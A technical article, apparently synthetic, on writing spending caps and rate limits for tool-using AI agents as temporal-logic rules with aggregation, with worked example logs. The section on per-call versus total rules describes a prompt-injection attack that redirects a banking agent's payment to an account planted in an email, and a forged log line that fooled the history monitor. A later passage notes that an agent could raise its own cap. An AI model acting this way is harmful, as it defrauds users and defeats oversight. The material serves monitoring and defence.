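# Spending caps and rate limits as temporal logic rules over AI agents' tool calls

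## Tool-call logs, temporal logic and rules about totals

A spending cap limits the total someone may spend in a given period, and a rate limit restricts how often they may do something in that period. Both are familiar from bank cards and web services. AI agents need them too. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling outside software, and with the right tools it can pay suppliers, issue refunds or run up charges on a metered service without a person checking each step. A rule like "at most $250 in 24 hours" leaves out details that someone must settle before a program can apply it.

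Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order and timing of events, can fill the gaps. The one that suits spending rules is metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). It is "metric" because its operators look back over a stated span of time, and "first-order" because it has variables for data such as payees and amounts. A monitor, a program that reads a log and reports where it violates a formula, can check any rule written in MFOTL without new code for each rule.

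### From tool calls to a trace

A tool is a function that software offers to the model, such as looking up the weather, searching a mailbox or sending money. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to software, and the *Tools* (2026) part of its specification describes the format of a call. The caller sends a message with an id, the tool's name and the arguments. The reply contains the same id, some content and a flag, `isError`, for calls that the tool could not carry out.

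The Model Context Protocol has no session to link one call to the next, so a server that keeps a shopping cart has to issue an identifier for the cart and look it up on every later call. A running total also has to be stored outside the protocol. The protocol lists rate limiting among a server's duties, but it doesn't provide the memory that a rate limit needs.

The obvious memory is a log. For a logic to work on it, each call has to become an event, meaning a name with arguments. A payment can become

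`pay(c, g, p, a)`

where `c` is the call identifier, `g` the agent, `p` the payee and `a` the amount in dollars. A call identifier is a value unique to one tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for recording what AI software does, has an example in which a weather lookup and its result carry the same identifier, so that anyone reading the log can match the two. The id in the message itself won't always serve for this. Under the Model Context Protocol a server may answer a call with a request for more input, and the client must then retry under a new id. One payment can therefore leave two requests with two ids behind it, and whoever writes the log has to fold them into one call.

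The time-ordered log of calls and results is the trace. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, model it as a sequence of time points, each with events and a timestamp. A time point is a position in the trace (0, 1, 2 and so on), and its timestamp is the clock time. Timestamps may repeat but never decrease, and they must eventually pass any given value, so a trace cannot stay at noon forever. Repeated timestamps are common when the clock is coarse. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain that MonPoly, their monitor for MFOTL, keeps events at different time points in order even when the timestamps are equal, but does not order events at the same time point.

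Someone has to decide how tool calls are recorded in the trace, and mistakes there can affect whether a rule works. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) converted recorded agent runs from three public collections into events for MonPoly. One run had four calls: search a database, read, confirm a deletion, delete. The trace contained only two events, an approval and a destructive action, because the mapping ignored read-only calls and, for the most general rules, dropped the arguments. A rule about approvals still works on such a trace, but a rule about money needs the amounts. The mapping also relied on keywords in the tools' names, and it classified 47 of 54 hand-labelled names exactly right. Errors like these would matter for a spending cap, because a payment tool with an unexpected name would not be recorded as a payment and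 its amounts would be missing from the total.

The same study found that all three collections record the order of calls but not timestamps, so they can't be used to check a rule that includes a period such as "24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues propose that future collections record twelve fields per event, including a timestamp, the actor, the tool, the recipient and a session identifier. These fields suit rules about approvals and permissions, but a spending cap also needs the amount and the call identifier, and neither has its own field.

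### Predicates, "once" and "since"

The simplest MFOTL formula is a predicate with variables, such as `pay(c, g, p, a)` above. At each time point, it holds for exactly the variable values that match an event there. If the only event there is a $90 payment to Acme, the formula holds only when `p` is Acme and `a` is 90. A formula therefore has a set of answers at each time point, like a database query. Adding a condition narrows the set. For example, the answers to `pay(c, g, p, a) AND a > 100` are the payments of more than $100.

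"Once" looks back. A rule of Kekatos and colleagues lets an agent export a data object only if someone gave consent within the last 24 hours, and the part about consent is

`ONCE[0,24h] consent(o)`

This holds at the present time point if a `consent` event for the object `o` occurs at that point or an earlier one, with a timestamp between 0 and 24 hours before the present one. The present time point counts because the interval starts at zero. The number of events in between doesn't matter.

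"Since" adds a condition on everything that happened after the event in question. Basin and colleagues use it for a withdrawal limit that applies only while a flag is on. For an agent `g` the flag would be

`(NOT limit_off(g)) SINCE limit_on(g)`

This formula holds when someone has switched the limit on and nobody has switched it off since. More exactly, `A SINCE B` holds at time point i if `B` holds at some time point j, no later than i, and `A` holds at every time point after j up to and including i. An interval on the operator restricts how far back j can be. "Once" is the special case where `A` is always true. If the limit is switched on and off at the same time point, the formula still holds there, because `A` only has to hold after j.

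A policy is a formula that must hold at every time point and for all values of its variables. The export rule in full is

`ALWAYS FORALL o. export(o) IMPLIES ONCE[0,24h] consent(o)`

A monitor for such a policy checks its negation. At each time point, it searches for values that satisfy `export(o) AND NOT ONCE[0,24h] consent(o)`, and every set of values it finds is a violation. This is more useful than a bare alarm because the output shows which object the agent exported and when. Kekatos and colleagues ran the rule on a short log with consent at hour 0, exports at hours 12 and 48, renewed consent at hour 50 and a last export at hour 60. MonPoly reported only the export at hour 48. They had to write the log themselves because they had no recorded timestamps, so the result is evidence of what the language can express, but not of how often agents act on stale consent.

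### A rule on one call and a rule on a total

A per-call limit is a bound on the amount of a single call:

`ALWAYS FORALL c, g, p, a. pay(c, g, p, a) IMPLIES a <= 100`

A cap on the size of a single payment needs neither "once" nor "since". A program can check it from the call alone, which takes little computation, but an agent can easily get around it by making several smaller payments. Most of the guardrails that agents come with, meaning the run-time checks on whether a proposed call may go ahead, are of this sort. Kekatos and colleagues give typical examples, such as refusing a transfer above some amount, restricting the agent to a list of tools, and asking the user before any deletion. Such rules depend on the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session.

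A pending tool call doesn't always contain enough information to judge whether it is safe. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and then sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number the lookup returned. In the other, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of a malicious email. The two transfers look the same on their own, but a rule over the run's history can distinguish them by checking whether the payee appeared in earlier account data. In one model's banking runs, this rule raised an alarm on 24% of harmless runs, compared with 44% for a rule against any unapproved transfer. It also detected fewer successful attacks, 70% compared with 79%.

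Those percentages of harmless runs come from only 25 runs, in which false alarms fell from 11 to 6. Across all the models in the collection, the history rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs. It could not have added any, because it can only fire where the cruder rule does. An attacker can forge the history, though. One planted line in the right format made the attacker's account look familiar in 94% of the runs that the rule would have caught, until Kekatos and colleagues tightened the rule to accept only answers to lookups that the agent had made.

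The consent rule and the payee rule both check past events, and a single earlier event is enough to decide either one. A spending cap limits the sum of amounts within a window, so its verdict depends on every payment in that window. In an example from the MonPoly paper, the rule allows at most $10,000 in 30 days, and Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30. Basin and colleagues report that the monitor outputs nothing for the first withdrawal but prints a violation for the second, identical call, with the values 12000 and Alice.

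Temporal logic without aggregation has no natural way to express a limit on total spending, because its operators take true-or-false values and return true-or-false values, not numbers. The operator "once" can check whether there was a payment of $90 in the last day, but it cannot add up that day's payments.

One could try to express the $250 cap without a sum over all payments by listing the combinations that exceed it. With a per-call limit of $100, it takes at least three payments to pass $250, so the formula could forbid any three different payments in the window that add up to more than that. Because the amounts may be smaller, it must also forbid any such four, any such five, and so on. If the smallest payment is one cent, the list ends at 25,001 payments. The formula is then finite but too long to read, and raising the cap would make it longer. If a metered service can charge ever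 smaller fractions of a cent, the list never ends. The formula also needs addition, which plain MFOTL doesn't have. Basin and colleagues had to extend the logic with functions such as addition, as well as with the aggregation formula, which computes a sum, count, maximum or average over everything that satisfies another formula.

Another option is to have ordinary code keep the running total and write it to the log as an event. The rule then only has to compare two numbers. But the code now determines how far back the total reaches, whose payments it includes and how refunds are treated, and the formula shows none of this. Kekatos and colleagues grant that a rule engine with memory could replace their history rules. They favor the logic because it states the rule explicitly, with a fixed meaning, and leaves the evaluation to a reusable engine. That argument seems even stronger for totals,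 because so much of the rule lies in how the total is calculated.

### The example log

Suppose an agent named `buyer` has a per-call limit of $100 and a spending cap of $250 in 24 hours. It makes five calls on a Monday and Tuesday in winter.

| Call | Time (UTC) | What the agent does | Result in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Monday 12:00:00 | pays Acme $90 | paid |
| c2 | Monday 12:00:00 | pays Acme $90 | paid |
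| c3 | Monday 22:00 | pays Beta $60 | timed out |
| c4 | Tuesday 01:00 | obtains a refund of c1 | refunded |
| c5 | Tuesday 06:00 | pays Acme $90 | paid |

The first call in the trace is the event `pay(c1, buyer, Acme, 90)`, and the other payments follow the same pattern. The refund is `refund(c4, buyer, c1, 90)`, where the third argument identifies the refunded call. Calls c1 and c2 fall within the same second, so they have separate time points but the same timestamp, and their events differ only in their identifiers.

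The log is misleading about c3, because Beta did receive the $60. A timeout means only that the caller stopped waiting. OpenTelemetry lists "timeout" as an example value for the type of error an operation ended with, so a log that follows the convention would record c3 as an error, along with calls that did fail.

No payment is larger than $90, so a guardrail that only checks each call against the per-call limit would have allowed all four. It is not yet clear whether the agent has broken its $250 cap. That depends on whether c1 and c2 count as two payments or one, which period "24 hours" refers to, whether a refund frees up room under the cap, and what the rule assumes about a call that timed out.

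## How a sum is written, and how equal payments get lost

By Tuesday 06:00 the agent `buyer` has made four payments within 18 hours, worth $330 in all. For now we count every `pay` event, including the one that timed out, and ignore the refund. Three formulas for the 24-hour total look almost alike but give $150, $240 and $330 on this log. They differ only in how many details of each payment they keep before adding.

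### The parts of an aggregation formula

Basin and colleagues add a single construct to MFOTL for all sums, counts, maxima, minima and averages. In plain characters it is

`[OP_t z. A](y; g)`

`A` is an ordinary formula that picks out the events of interest. `OP` is the operator, such as `SUM`, and `t` is the aggregated term, meaning the quantity to add up. The grouping variables `g` determine who gets a separate total, and the variable `y` receives the result. The bound variables `z` take part in the calculation but don't appear in the answer. The total for the spending cap is then

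`[SUM_a c, p, a. ONCE[0,24h) pay(c, g, p, a)](s; g)`

`s` is the sum of the amounts `a` over all combinations of `c`, `p` and `a` for which agent `g` made that payment in the last 24 hours. The round bracket after `24h` excludes a payment that is exactly 24 hours old. The aggregated term can also be a calculation. If `pay` had another argument `f` for a fee, replacing the first `a` with `a + f` would add the fees to the sum.

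An aggregation formula has answers at each time point, just as `pay` does. Here each answer is a pair of a total and an agent, and at Tuesday 06:00 the only one is 330 with `buyer`. The cap compares that total with a number:

`ALWAYS FORALL g, s. [SUM_a c, p, a. ONCE[0,24h) pay(c, g, p, a)](s; g) IMPLIES s <= 250`

For such a formula to be meaningful, the result variable can't also be a grouping variable, and the aggregated term may only use variables that occur free in `A`. No variable may appear twice in the two lists, and every free variable of `A` must be in one of them. Whoever writes the rule must therefore decide, for each detail of a payment, whether to keep a separate total for each value or add across all values. If `p` moves to the grouping variables, `buyer` gets one total of $270 for Acme and another of $60 for Beta, and the $250 cap applies to each payee separately. With no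 grouping variables, there is one total for all agents.

To evaluate the formula, a monitor first fixes the grouping variables, say `g` = `buyer`. It then finds every tuple of values for the bound variables that makes `A` true, where a tuple is a list such as (c1, Acme, 90). For each tuple, it computes the aggregated term and puts the result into a multiset, a collection in which the same value can occur several times. Finally, it applies the operator to the multiset, which for a sum means adding each value as many times as it occurs.

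The values being summed form a multiset, but they come from a set of tuples, which holds each tuple only once. Basin and colleagues give an example with the tuples (1, b), (2, b) and (1, c), summing over the first entry. The multiset contains 1, 2 and 1, so the sum is 4. Both 1s are counted because their tuples differ in the second entry. If both tuples had been (1, b), the set would have held only one of them, and the 1 would have been counted once.

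Aggregation in logic is older than this construct. *Logics with aggregate operators* (Hella, Libkin and colleagues, 2001) added it to first-order logic without time, to study what such a logic can express. Its operators produce a number that can be used directly in a comparison, whereas the construct above produces a formula with a variable for the number. *Temporal conditions and integrity constraints in active database systems* (Sistla and Wolfson, 1995) included time, using two formulas to select the time points and then a database query to select the values to aggregate from them. Several other monitors could aggregate over events but had no grouping, so they couldn't keep a separate total for each agent. *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues, 2020) gave a machine-checked proof that a monitor for a larger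 logic, with regular expressions and aggregations, is correct.

### The $10,000 rule beside its SQL form

The construct closely follows SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The opening example of Basin and colleagues is a rule against fraud, under which nobody may withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days:

`ALWAYS FORALL u, s. [SUM_a a. ONCE[0,31) withdraw(u, a)](s; u) IMPLIES s <= 10000`

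An SQL query that finds the offenders at one given moment is

`SELECT u, SUM(a) AS s FROM W GROUP BY u HAVING SUM(a) > 10000`

| In the formula | In the query | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `ALWAYS` | nothing | check at every time point |
| `FORALL u, s` | nothing | for every user and every total |
| `SUM_a` | `SUM(a)` | add up the amounts |
| the `a` before the dot | nothing | the amount is a bound variable |
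| `ONCE[0,31) withdraw(u, a)` | `FROM W` | withdrawals of the last 31 days |
| `s` in `(s; u)` | `AS s` | name of the total |
| `u` in `(s; u)` | `GROUP BY u` | one total for each user |
| `IMPLIES s <= 10000` | `HAVING SUM(a) > 10000` | the limit |

The formula and the query use opposite comparisons because the formula states what must hold, while the query finds violations. In practice, a monitor checks the formula's negation, so both search for totals above $10,000.

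The query looks shorter mainly because it leaves out time. `W` is a table containing exactly the withdrawals of the 31 days before the given moment, and something else has to refill it for each new moment. The full SQL version by Basin and colleagues joins a table of all time points with the table of withdrawals, keeps pairs at most 30 days apart, and groups by time point as well as by user. It needs a separate table of time points because some time points may have no withdrawal. In the logic, `ONCE` and `ALWAYS` handle all of this.

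### Bob's missing three dollars

The rule and the query also differ in a way that affects the total. Suppose Bob withdraws $9 and $3 on day 5 and another $3 on day 8. He has withdrawn $15 by day 8, but Basin and colleagues show that the formula gives $12 on both days.

On day 5, the body of the formula, `ONCE[0,31) withdraw(u, a)`, is true for Bob with the amounts 9 and 3. Bob withdrew $3 on day 5 and withdraws $3 again on day 8, but the body is still true for only those two amounts. "Once" only requires that at least one matching withdrawal exists in the window, so the second $3 withdrawal doesn't add a tuple to the set, and the sum stays the same.

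SQL gives $15 if `W` has a row for each withdrawal, because SQL keeps repeated rows unless the query contains `DISTINCT`. The formula and query above can therefore give different results for the same account.

The solution in the article is to make the tuples different. Suppose the predicate `ts(t)` is true when `t` is the timestamp of the time point. The sum becomes

`[SUM_a a, t. ONCE[0,31) (withdraw(u, a) AND ts(t))](s; u)`

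On day 8 the tuples are (9, 5), (3, 5) and (3, 8), and the total is $15. Basin and colleagues use this version when they restate the rule as the first of six test policies. The inner parentheses keep `ts(t)` inside `ONCE`. If it were outside, `t` would be the present timestamp, 8, for every withdrawal, and the two $3 withdrawals would merge again.

Adding the timestamp helps only if the timestamps differ. This rule measures time in days, so two equal withdrawals on the same day would share a timestamp and still count as one.

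### The same loss on the example log

The events in the example log carry a call identifier, so the cap formula at the start of the section gives the right total of $330. It's easy to lose the identifier, though. Someone who thinks of the cap as a rule about agents and amounts might write

`[SUM_a a. EXISTS c, p. ONCE[0,24h) pay(c, g, p, a)](s; g)`

This tidier-looking formula doesn't mean the same thing, because `EXISTS c, p` removes the identifier and the payee before the monitor builds the multiset, leaving only the amount of a payment. The table shows the totals for `buyer` at Tuesday 06:00, depending on which details the formula keeps.

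| Details kept for each payment | Tuples | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| amount | (90), (60) | $150 |
| amount, payee | (90, Acme), (60, Beta) | $150 |
| amount, timestamp | (90, Mon 12:00), (60, Mon 22:00), (90, Tue 06:00) | $240 |
| amount, call identifier | (90, c1), (90, c2), (60, c3), (90, c5) | $330 |

Only the version with call identifiers shows that the agent has exceeded its $250 cap. Of the wrong totals, $240 is perhaps the most dangerous, because it looks plausible and comes from a formula that has already been repaired once.

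Basin and colleagues mention another option for events with equal timestamps, a predicate that also records the time point's position in the trace. On this log it gives $330, because c1 and c2 have separate time points. But if the program that writes the log puts everything from the same second at one time point, both calls have the same position. Without identifiers, the two payments would then be identical events at the same time point, which the logic treats as one event, so no formula could recover the missing $90.

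With positive amounts, merging payments can only lower the total, so a monitor for a cap can miss breaches but won't report false ones. The loss is greatest when payments are equal and close together, as they tend to be when an agent splits a payment. An agent that has to pay a $180 invoice under a $100 per-call limit may send two payments of $90 in a row, and c1 and c2 could be such a pair. If the agent paid Acme $9,000 in a hundred payments of $90, the version that keeps only amounts would give a total of $90. The version with timestamps would give the same total if all hundred payments went out in the same second.

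The twelve log fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose don't include a call identifier, so c1 and c2 would remain distinct only if some other field happened to differ. This would be the case, for example, if each call had its own approval or if the fields for the state before and after a call contained the account balance.

Call identifiers also help with the opposite error, in which the log contains one payment twice. Hallé (2017), in *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing*, describes delivery guarantees for systems that pass events between machines. Under "at least once" delivery no event gets lost, but some may arrive more than once, and the receiver has to deal with the copies. In a formula that keeps the identifier, two copies of c1 produce the same tuple and add $90 only once. Here the set does what a spending cap needs. (The payment does stay in the window until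 24 hours after the later copy.)

This works only if the body keeps the identifier without the timestamp. If it keeps both, and the log has one copy of c1 at 12:00:00 and another at 12:00:03, the tuples differ and the payment counts twice. A copy with a different amount also makes a second tuple. The identifier has to belong to the payment, not to a message about it, because a retry can have a new message id.

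### Counting repetitions throughout the logic

Basin and colleagues reject the idea of having the logic keep repeated rows, as SQL does. Each answer to a formula would then need a multiplicity, the number of times it satisfies the formula (two for Bob's $3), and they see no good way to define multiplicities for the ordinary connectives.

With "or", the multiplicity of an answer to `A OR B` could be the larger of its multiplicities for `A` and for `B`, or it could be their sum. Either choice seems reasonable until one tries it on payments. Suppose an agent makes one $90 payment by card and another by bank transfer. These two formulas are equivalent in ordinary logic:

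`EXISTS c. (card(c, g, a) OR bank(c, g, a))`

`(EXISTS c. card(c, g, a)) OR (EXISTS c. bank(c, g, a))`

If `EXISTS` adds multiplicities, as SQL does when it drops a column, and "or" takes the larger multiplicity, the two formulas give different totals. In the upper formula, the two calls stay separate until `EXISTS` adds them, so 90 has multiplicity two and the total is $180. In the lower formula, 90 appears once on each side of the "or", so its multiplicity stays one and the total is $90. Someone who rearranged a rule by the usual laws of logic could change the total without noticing.

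If "or" adds multiplicities instead, the two formulas agree, but a payment that meets both conditions counts twice, as a $90 payment to Acme would under `p = Acme OR a > 50`. Basin and colleagues consider negation even harder. Suppose `NOT A` has multiplicity one for an answer that fails `A` and zero for an answer that satisfies it. Then negating twice turns a multiplicity of two into one.

These objections are strong against multiplicities everywhere in the logic. They don't rule out a special rule for sums alone, and Santoso and Felderer (2019), in *Specification-Driven Predictive Business Process Monitoring*, have one. Their language describes what a machine-learning model should predict from the logs of a business process, such as the total cost of a case. A sum is written over positions in the log:

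`sum(e[x].cost; where x = 1:last)`

The variable `x` ranges over the positions of the events, from first to last, and an optional condition selects some of them. In one of the paper's examples, four events each have a cost of 3, and the second and fourth are validations. The sum over all events covers positions 1 to 4 and is 12, while the sum over validations covers positions 2 and 4 and is 6. Equal costs at different positions are counted separately, so someone writing a rule can't lose a payment by forgetting an identifier. If only the set of amounts were kept, as in the $12 version of Bob's total, both sums would be 3.

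This seems the safer default for a spending cap, but it is less flexible. The language has no grouping variables, so it can't return totals for all agents at once. A condition can compare each event's agent with the current event's agent, which gives one agent's total at a time. The sum also skips any event whose amount is missing, so a badly recorded payment would be left out without warning. A second copy of a payment at a new position would be counted again. Santoso and Felderer exclude such copies by defining each event in a log as having an identifier and occurring at most once. Somebody still has to ensure that each payment has exactly one identity, whichever language the rule is in.

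### Agents with no total

An agent that has made no payments in the window has, in a sense, spent $0. The grouped sum nevertheless gives no answer for it. The definition in Basin and colleagues requires a non-empty multiset whenever there are grouping variables. Without that requirement, every name that never occurs in the log would also have a total of zero, and the list of answers would be infinite. When there are no grouping variables, the list can have only one entry, so a sum over an empty log gives 0. (SQL returns the special value `NULL` in that case.)

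A missing total is harmless for a simple cap, because a user who has spent nothing can't have exceeded the limit. It matters when a rule combines two totals. One example in the article forbids further withdrawals by a user whose balance has been negative throughout the past week. The formula treats the balance as negative when `w > d`, where `w` is the sum of the user's withdrawals and `d` is the sum of the user's deposits. But if a user has withdrawn money and never deposited any, `d` has no value and the comparison can't be true. By the article's definition, the rule then never applies to that user, even though the balance is negative.

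To repair it, one has to supply the zero. The formula for deposits becomes "either the sum is `d`, or there is no sum and `d` is 0", where the second part is

`(ONCE EXISTS a. withdraw(u, a)) AND (NOT ONCE EXISTS a. deposit(u, a)) AND d = 0`

The condition on withdrawals limits this to users who appear in the log. Any rule that subtracts refunds from payments needs the same care, because most agents will have no refunds on most days.

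### Formulas with infinitely many answers

The formula `NOT pay(c, g, p, a)` is true for every payment that has not happened. At any moment there are infinitely many of these, and a sum over them has no ordinary value. The definition assigns a special marker for "infinite" so that the formula still has a meaning, but no monitor could list all the tuples.

Basin and colleagues therefore limit their monitor to a fragment of the language in which a formula's form guarantees finitely many answers. Event predicates qualify because only finitely many events occur at a time point. Negations and comparisons may filter answers that another part of the formula has already produced. For example, `NOT (s <= 250)` alone is true for infinitely many numbers, but when it is combined with the sum for `buyer`, the monitor only has to test it on 330. A formula may also introduce a new variable if the others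 determine its value, as in `z = x + y`, but it may not introduce `y` through `x < y`, which infinitely many values of `y` satisfy.

The fragment excludes some formulas that always have finitely many answers, such as `(x = y) SINCE p(x, y)`, because they don't have the required form. Spending caps fit in the fragment, and so do all six test policies in the article, three of which concern maxima, averages and peaks.

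### One breach and many reports

A cap that begins with `ALWAYS` applies at every time point, whether or not a payment happens there. In the example log, the total first exceeds $250 at 06:00 on Tuesday, when c5 raises it to $330. It stays there until 12:00, when c1 and c2 turn 24 hours old and the total falls to $150. Suppose the agent looks up two prices between 06:00 and 12:00, and Acme refunds another payment at 07:00. If the trace includes those events, the monitor reports 330 with `buyer` three more times, and one of these alarms is for a refund. None of the four reports includes c5, the call that broke the cap.

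Adding the current payment to the condition solves both problems:

`ALWAYS FORALL c, g, p, a, s. (pay(c, g, p, a) AND [SUM_b d, q, b. ONCE[0,24h) pay(d, g, q, b)](s; g)) IMPLIES s <= 250`

The rule now applies only when there is a payment. For c5, the monitor reports the call (c5), the agent (`buyer`), the payee (Acme), the amount (90) and the total (330). The total includes c5 because the window starts at zero. As long as the cap is fixed, this version also catches every breach, since a total of past payments can rise only when there is a new one.

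The payments inside the sum use separate variables, `d`, `q` and `b`, to distinguish them from the current payment. If the rule used `c` in both places and listed it as a grouping variable, each group would contain a single payment. The total would never exceed $90 on this log, and the spending cap would become a $250 limit on each call.

The monitor reports the payment that took the total over the limit, which may not be the one to question. If c5 had been an urgent $20 payment, the total would have been $260 and the monitor would still have reported c5, although c1 and c2 account for most of the money. Another $1 payment before noon would trigger another report. That seems right, because each payment that leaves the total above the cap is a breach, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of how far an agent has overspent.

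### Caps that users switch or set

A fixed cap applies to everyone all the time. The second test policy of Basin and colleagues applies only while a user has the limit switched on. It combines the sum with the flag from the previous section. For agents and the $250 cap it becomes

`ALWAYS FORALL g, s. (((NOT limit_off(g)) SINCE limit_on(g)) AND [SUM_a c, p, a. ONCE[0,24h) pay(c, g, p, a)](s; g)) IMPLIES s <= 250`

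The flag determines when the monitor checks the total, but it doesn't affect which payments the total includes. Suppose the owner of `buyer` switches the limit off at 05:00 on Tuesday and on again at 07:00. The monitor doesn't report c5 at 06:00, but at 07:00 it reports a total of $330, although the agent has done nothing since c5. An owner who had allowed that one payment on purpose might be surprised. The version that adds the current payment reports nothing at 07:00, but it would report even a one-dollar payment between then and noon. To leave out payments made while the limit was off, the flag has to move inside `ONCE`, next to `pay`, so that the monitor uses the flag's state at the time of each payment.

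In the third policy users choose the amount as well. An event `limit(g, m)` sets the limit for `g` to `m`, and the formula has to find the latest one:

`(NOT EXISTS n. limit(g, n)) SINCE limit(g, m)`

This is true for `m` if someone set the limit to `m` and nobody has set any limit since. The rule then requires `s <= m` instead of `s <= 250`. If two limits are set at the same time point, both count as the latest, because "since" only covers later time points. The total must then stay within both, so the lower limit applies.

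If nobody has set a limit for an agent, there is no `m`, and the rule allows the agent to spend any amount. Basin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every new account starts with a default limit, and users who want no limit can set a very high one. The on-off version has the same gap, since an agent has no cap if nobody has switched its limit on. For an agent with access to money, the log should probably contain a limit before the first payment.

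Basin and colleagues also find the logic most useful, compared with query languages, for changeable limits. CQL, a language for querying streams of events, handles the fixed cap in two short lines with a sliding window. It has no "since", so for the on-off limit they count how often each user has switched it on and off. Their printed query treats the limit as on when the two counts are equal, but they assume that the limit is initially off and that the two events alternate, so equal counts mean that it is off. If anything, the mistake supports their case, because it shows that the workaround is hard to get right. The workaround would also fail if someone switched on a limit that was already on, which "since" handles correctly. For limits that users set themselves, CQL needs the timestamp as extra data in each event.

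With both kinds of limit, the events that change the cap are in the same trace as the payments. If the agent can call the tool that produces these events, it can raise its own limit, and the formula will use the new amount. Each of these events needs an argument that identifies who made the change, and the rule should apply only the owner's changes.

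## Counts, maxima and averages

A rate limit needs only a small change to the formula for a spending cap. With `CNT` in place of `SUM`, the monitor counts the entries in the multiset and ignores their values. A limit of three payments in 24 hours is

`ALWAYS FORALL c, g, p, a, n. (pay(c, g, p, a) AND [CNT_d d, q, b. ONCE[0,24h) pay(d, g, q, b)](n; g)) IMPLIES n <= 3`

In the example log, `buyer` breaks this limit with c5, its fourth payment in 18 hours. The amounts don't matter, so four payments of one cent would also break it.

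### Three actuations in six hours

Kekatos and colleagues tested a rate limit on physical devices. An actuation is a command that makes a device do something, such as unlock a door, and their rule allows at most two actuations of the same device within six hours:

`ALWAYS FORALL d, n. [CNT_s s. ONCE[0,6h] actuate(d, s)](n; d) IMPLIES n <= 2`

Here `d` is the device and `s` is a sequence number. MonPoly received the negated form, `(c <- CNT s; d (ONCE[0,6] actuate(d,s))) AND c >= 3`. In this formula, `c` is the count, and the `d` after the semicolon is the grouping variable.

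The sequence number serves as a call identifier. Without it, even a thousand actuations of device 7 would merge and count as one, so this limit would never trigger. A spending cap without identifiers would still count payments of different sizes separately.

The log has actuations of device 7 at hours 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40. MonPoly reported only hour 5, when the count reached three. The rule doesn't fire on the later three calls because no six-hour span contains all of them. The article's summary describes those calls as more than six hours apart, but hours 30 and 33 are only three hours apart.

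Kekatos and colleagues wrote this log themselves, as with the consent rule, because none of their three collections of recorded runs has timestamps. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. STAC has 483 attacks made up of calls that look harmless one by one, and R-Judge has 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers compared the monitor's alarms on these records with the collections' own labels, without running any agent.

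Five general rules, each requiring approval before some kind of risky action, fired on 71.8% of the STAC attacks. On AgentDojo's GPT-4o runs, they fired on 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. Those runs contain no approvals, so the rules fired on every action of those kinds, and a keyword list would have given the same verdicts.

R-Judge includes 30 records about smart homes, traffic control and phones, which are the closest thing the study has to recorded actuations. The general rules flagged 6 of the 19 unsafe records and 3 of the 11 safe ones. The records have no timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rate limit.

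Like the consent log, the hand-written log shows that MFOTL can express the rule, but not how many of the rule's alarms would be false in practice. It also doesn't show whether two actuations in six hours is a sensible limit for any real device.

The twelve-field log format that Kekatos and colleagues propose would supply the timestamps, and its object field could hold the device. But it has no fields for the amount, the call identifier or the outcome. Without call identifiers, whoever prepared such a log for the six-hour rule would have to number the actuations, and a command recorded twice would probably get two numbers and be counted twice. The rule would also count failed commands, unless the fields for the state before and after a call revealed the failure.

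### Calls or payees

A count depends on which details the formula keeps, and sometimes it should keep fewer. Suppose the owner of `buyer` wants to limit how many different payees it pays in a day. The count is then

`[CNT_p p. EXISTS c, a. ONCE[0,24h) pay(c, g, p, a)](n; g)`

At Tuesday 06:00 this gives 2, one for Acme and one for Beta, while the count of calls is 4. The three payments to Acme count once because the call identifier is dropped, which was a mistake in the spending cap but is correct here.

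It is easy to get this wrong by changing only the subscript. The formula

`[CNT_p c, p, a. ONCE[0,24h) pay(c, g, p, a)](n; g)`

looks as if it counts payees, but it gives 4. The subscript determines which value goes into the multiset for each tuple, and there is still one tuple per call. SQL has the same distinction between `COUNT(p)` and `COUNT(DISTINCT p)`. In MFOTL, the writer instead adds an identifier to count calls and removes it to count payees.

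A limit on the number of payees restricts an agent that sends money to many accounts, but it doesn't restrict repeated payments to one account. It also relies on each payee having one name in the log. If Acme appears under two account numbers, it counts as two payees.

### Token buckets

Web services often use another kind of rate limit, the token bucket. The bucket has room for `b` tokens, starts full and gains `r` tokens an hour. When a call arrives `t` hours after the last update, the program sets

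`tokens = min(b, tokens + r * t)`

If the bucket has at least one token, the program removes one and runs the call. Otherwise, it refuses the call and removes nothing. The number `b` is the burst size, because a full bucket lets that many calls through at once.

In any interval of `T` hours, the number of calls that run is at most

`b + r * T`

The bucket has at most `b` tokens when an interval of length `T` starts and gains at most `r * T` during it. Each call uses one token, so the program allows at most `b + r * T` calls in the interval. Conversely, if an agent's calls stay within this bound on every interval, the program never refuses any of them. If it did refuse a call, the bucket would have lost no tokens to overflow since it was last full, so the calls since then, including the refused one, would exceed the bound.

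A windowed count limits calls over intervals of one length, while a token bucket limits them over intervals of every length, so the two can differ even when their average rates match. For example, a bucket with a burst size of 2 and a refill of one token every three hours has the same average rate as a limit of two calls in six hours, but its bound for six hours is 2 + 2 = 4 calls, twice the intended limit. Slowing the refill to one token every seven hours guarantees at most two calls in six hours, because the bound is then less than three.

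| Calls at hours | At most 2 in 6 hours | Burst 2, one token per 3 hours | Burst 2, one token per 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 5 | third call breaks the limit | all run | third call refused |
| 0, 0, 7, 7 | no violation | all run | fourth call refused |

The first row is the start of the log from Kekatos and colleagues. With the faster refill, the bucket has 1.67 tokens at hour 5, so it would allow the call that MonPoly reported. The slower refill blocks that call, but also blocks the fourth call in the second row, which the count allows. No choice of burst size and refill rate avoids both problems. To allow two calls at once, the bucket needs a burst size of at least 2. To prevent a third call within six hours, it must then take more than six hours to gain a token, but the count allows two more calls as soon as the first two leave the window.

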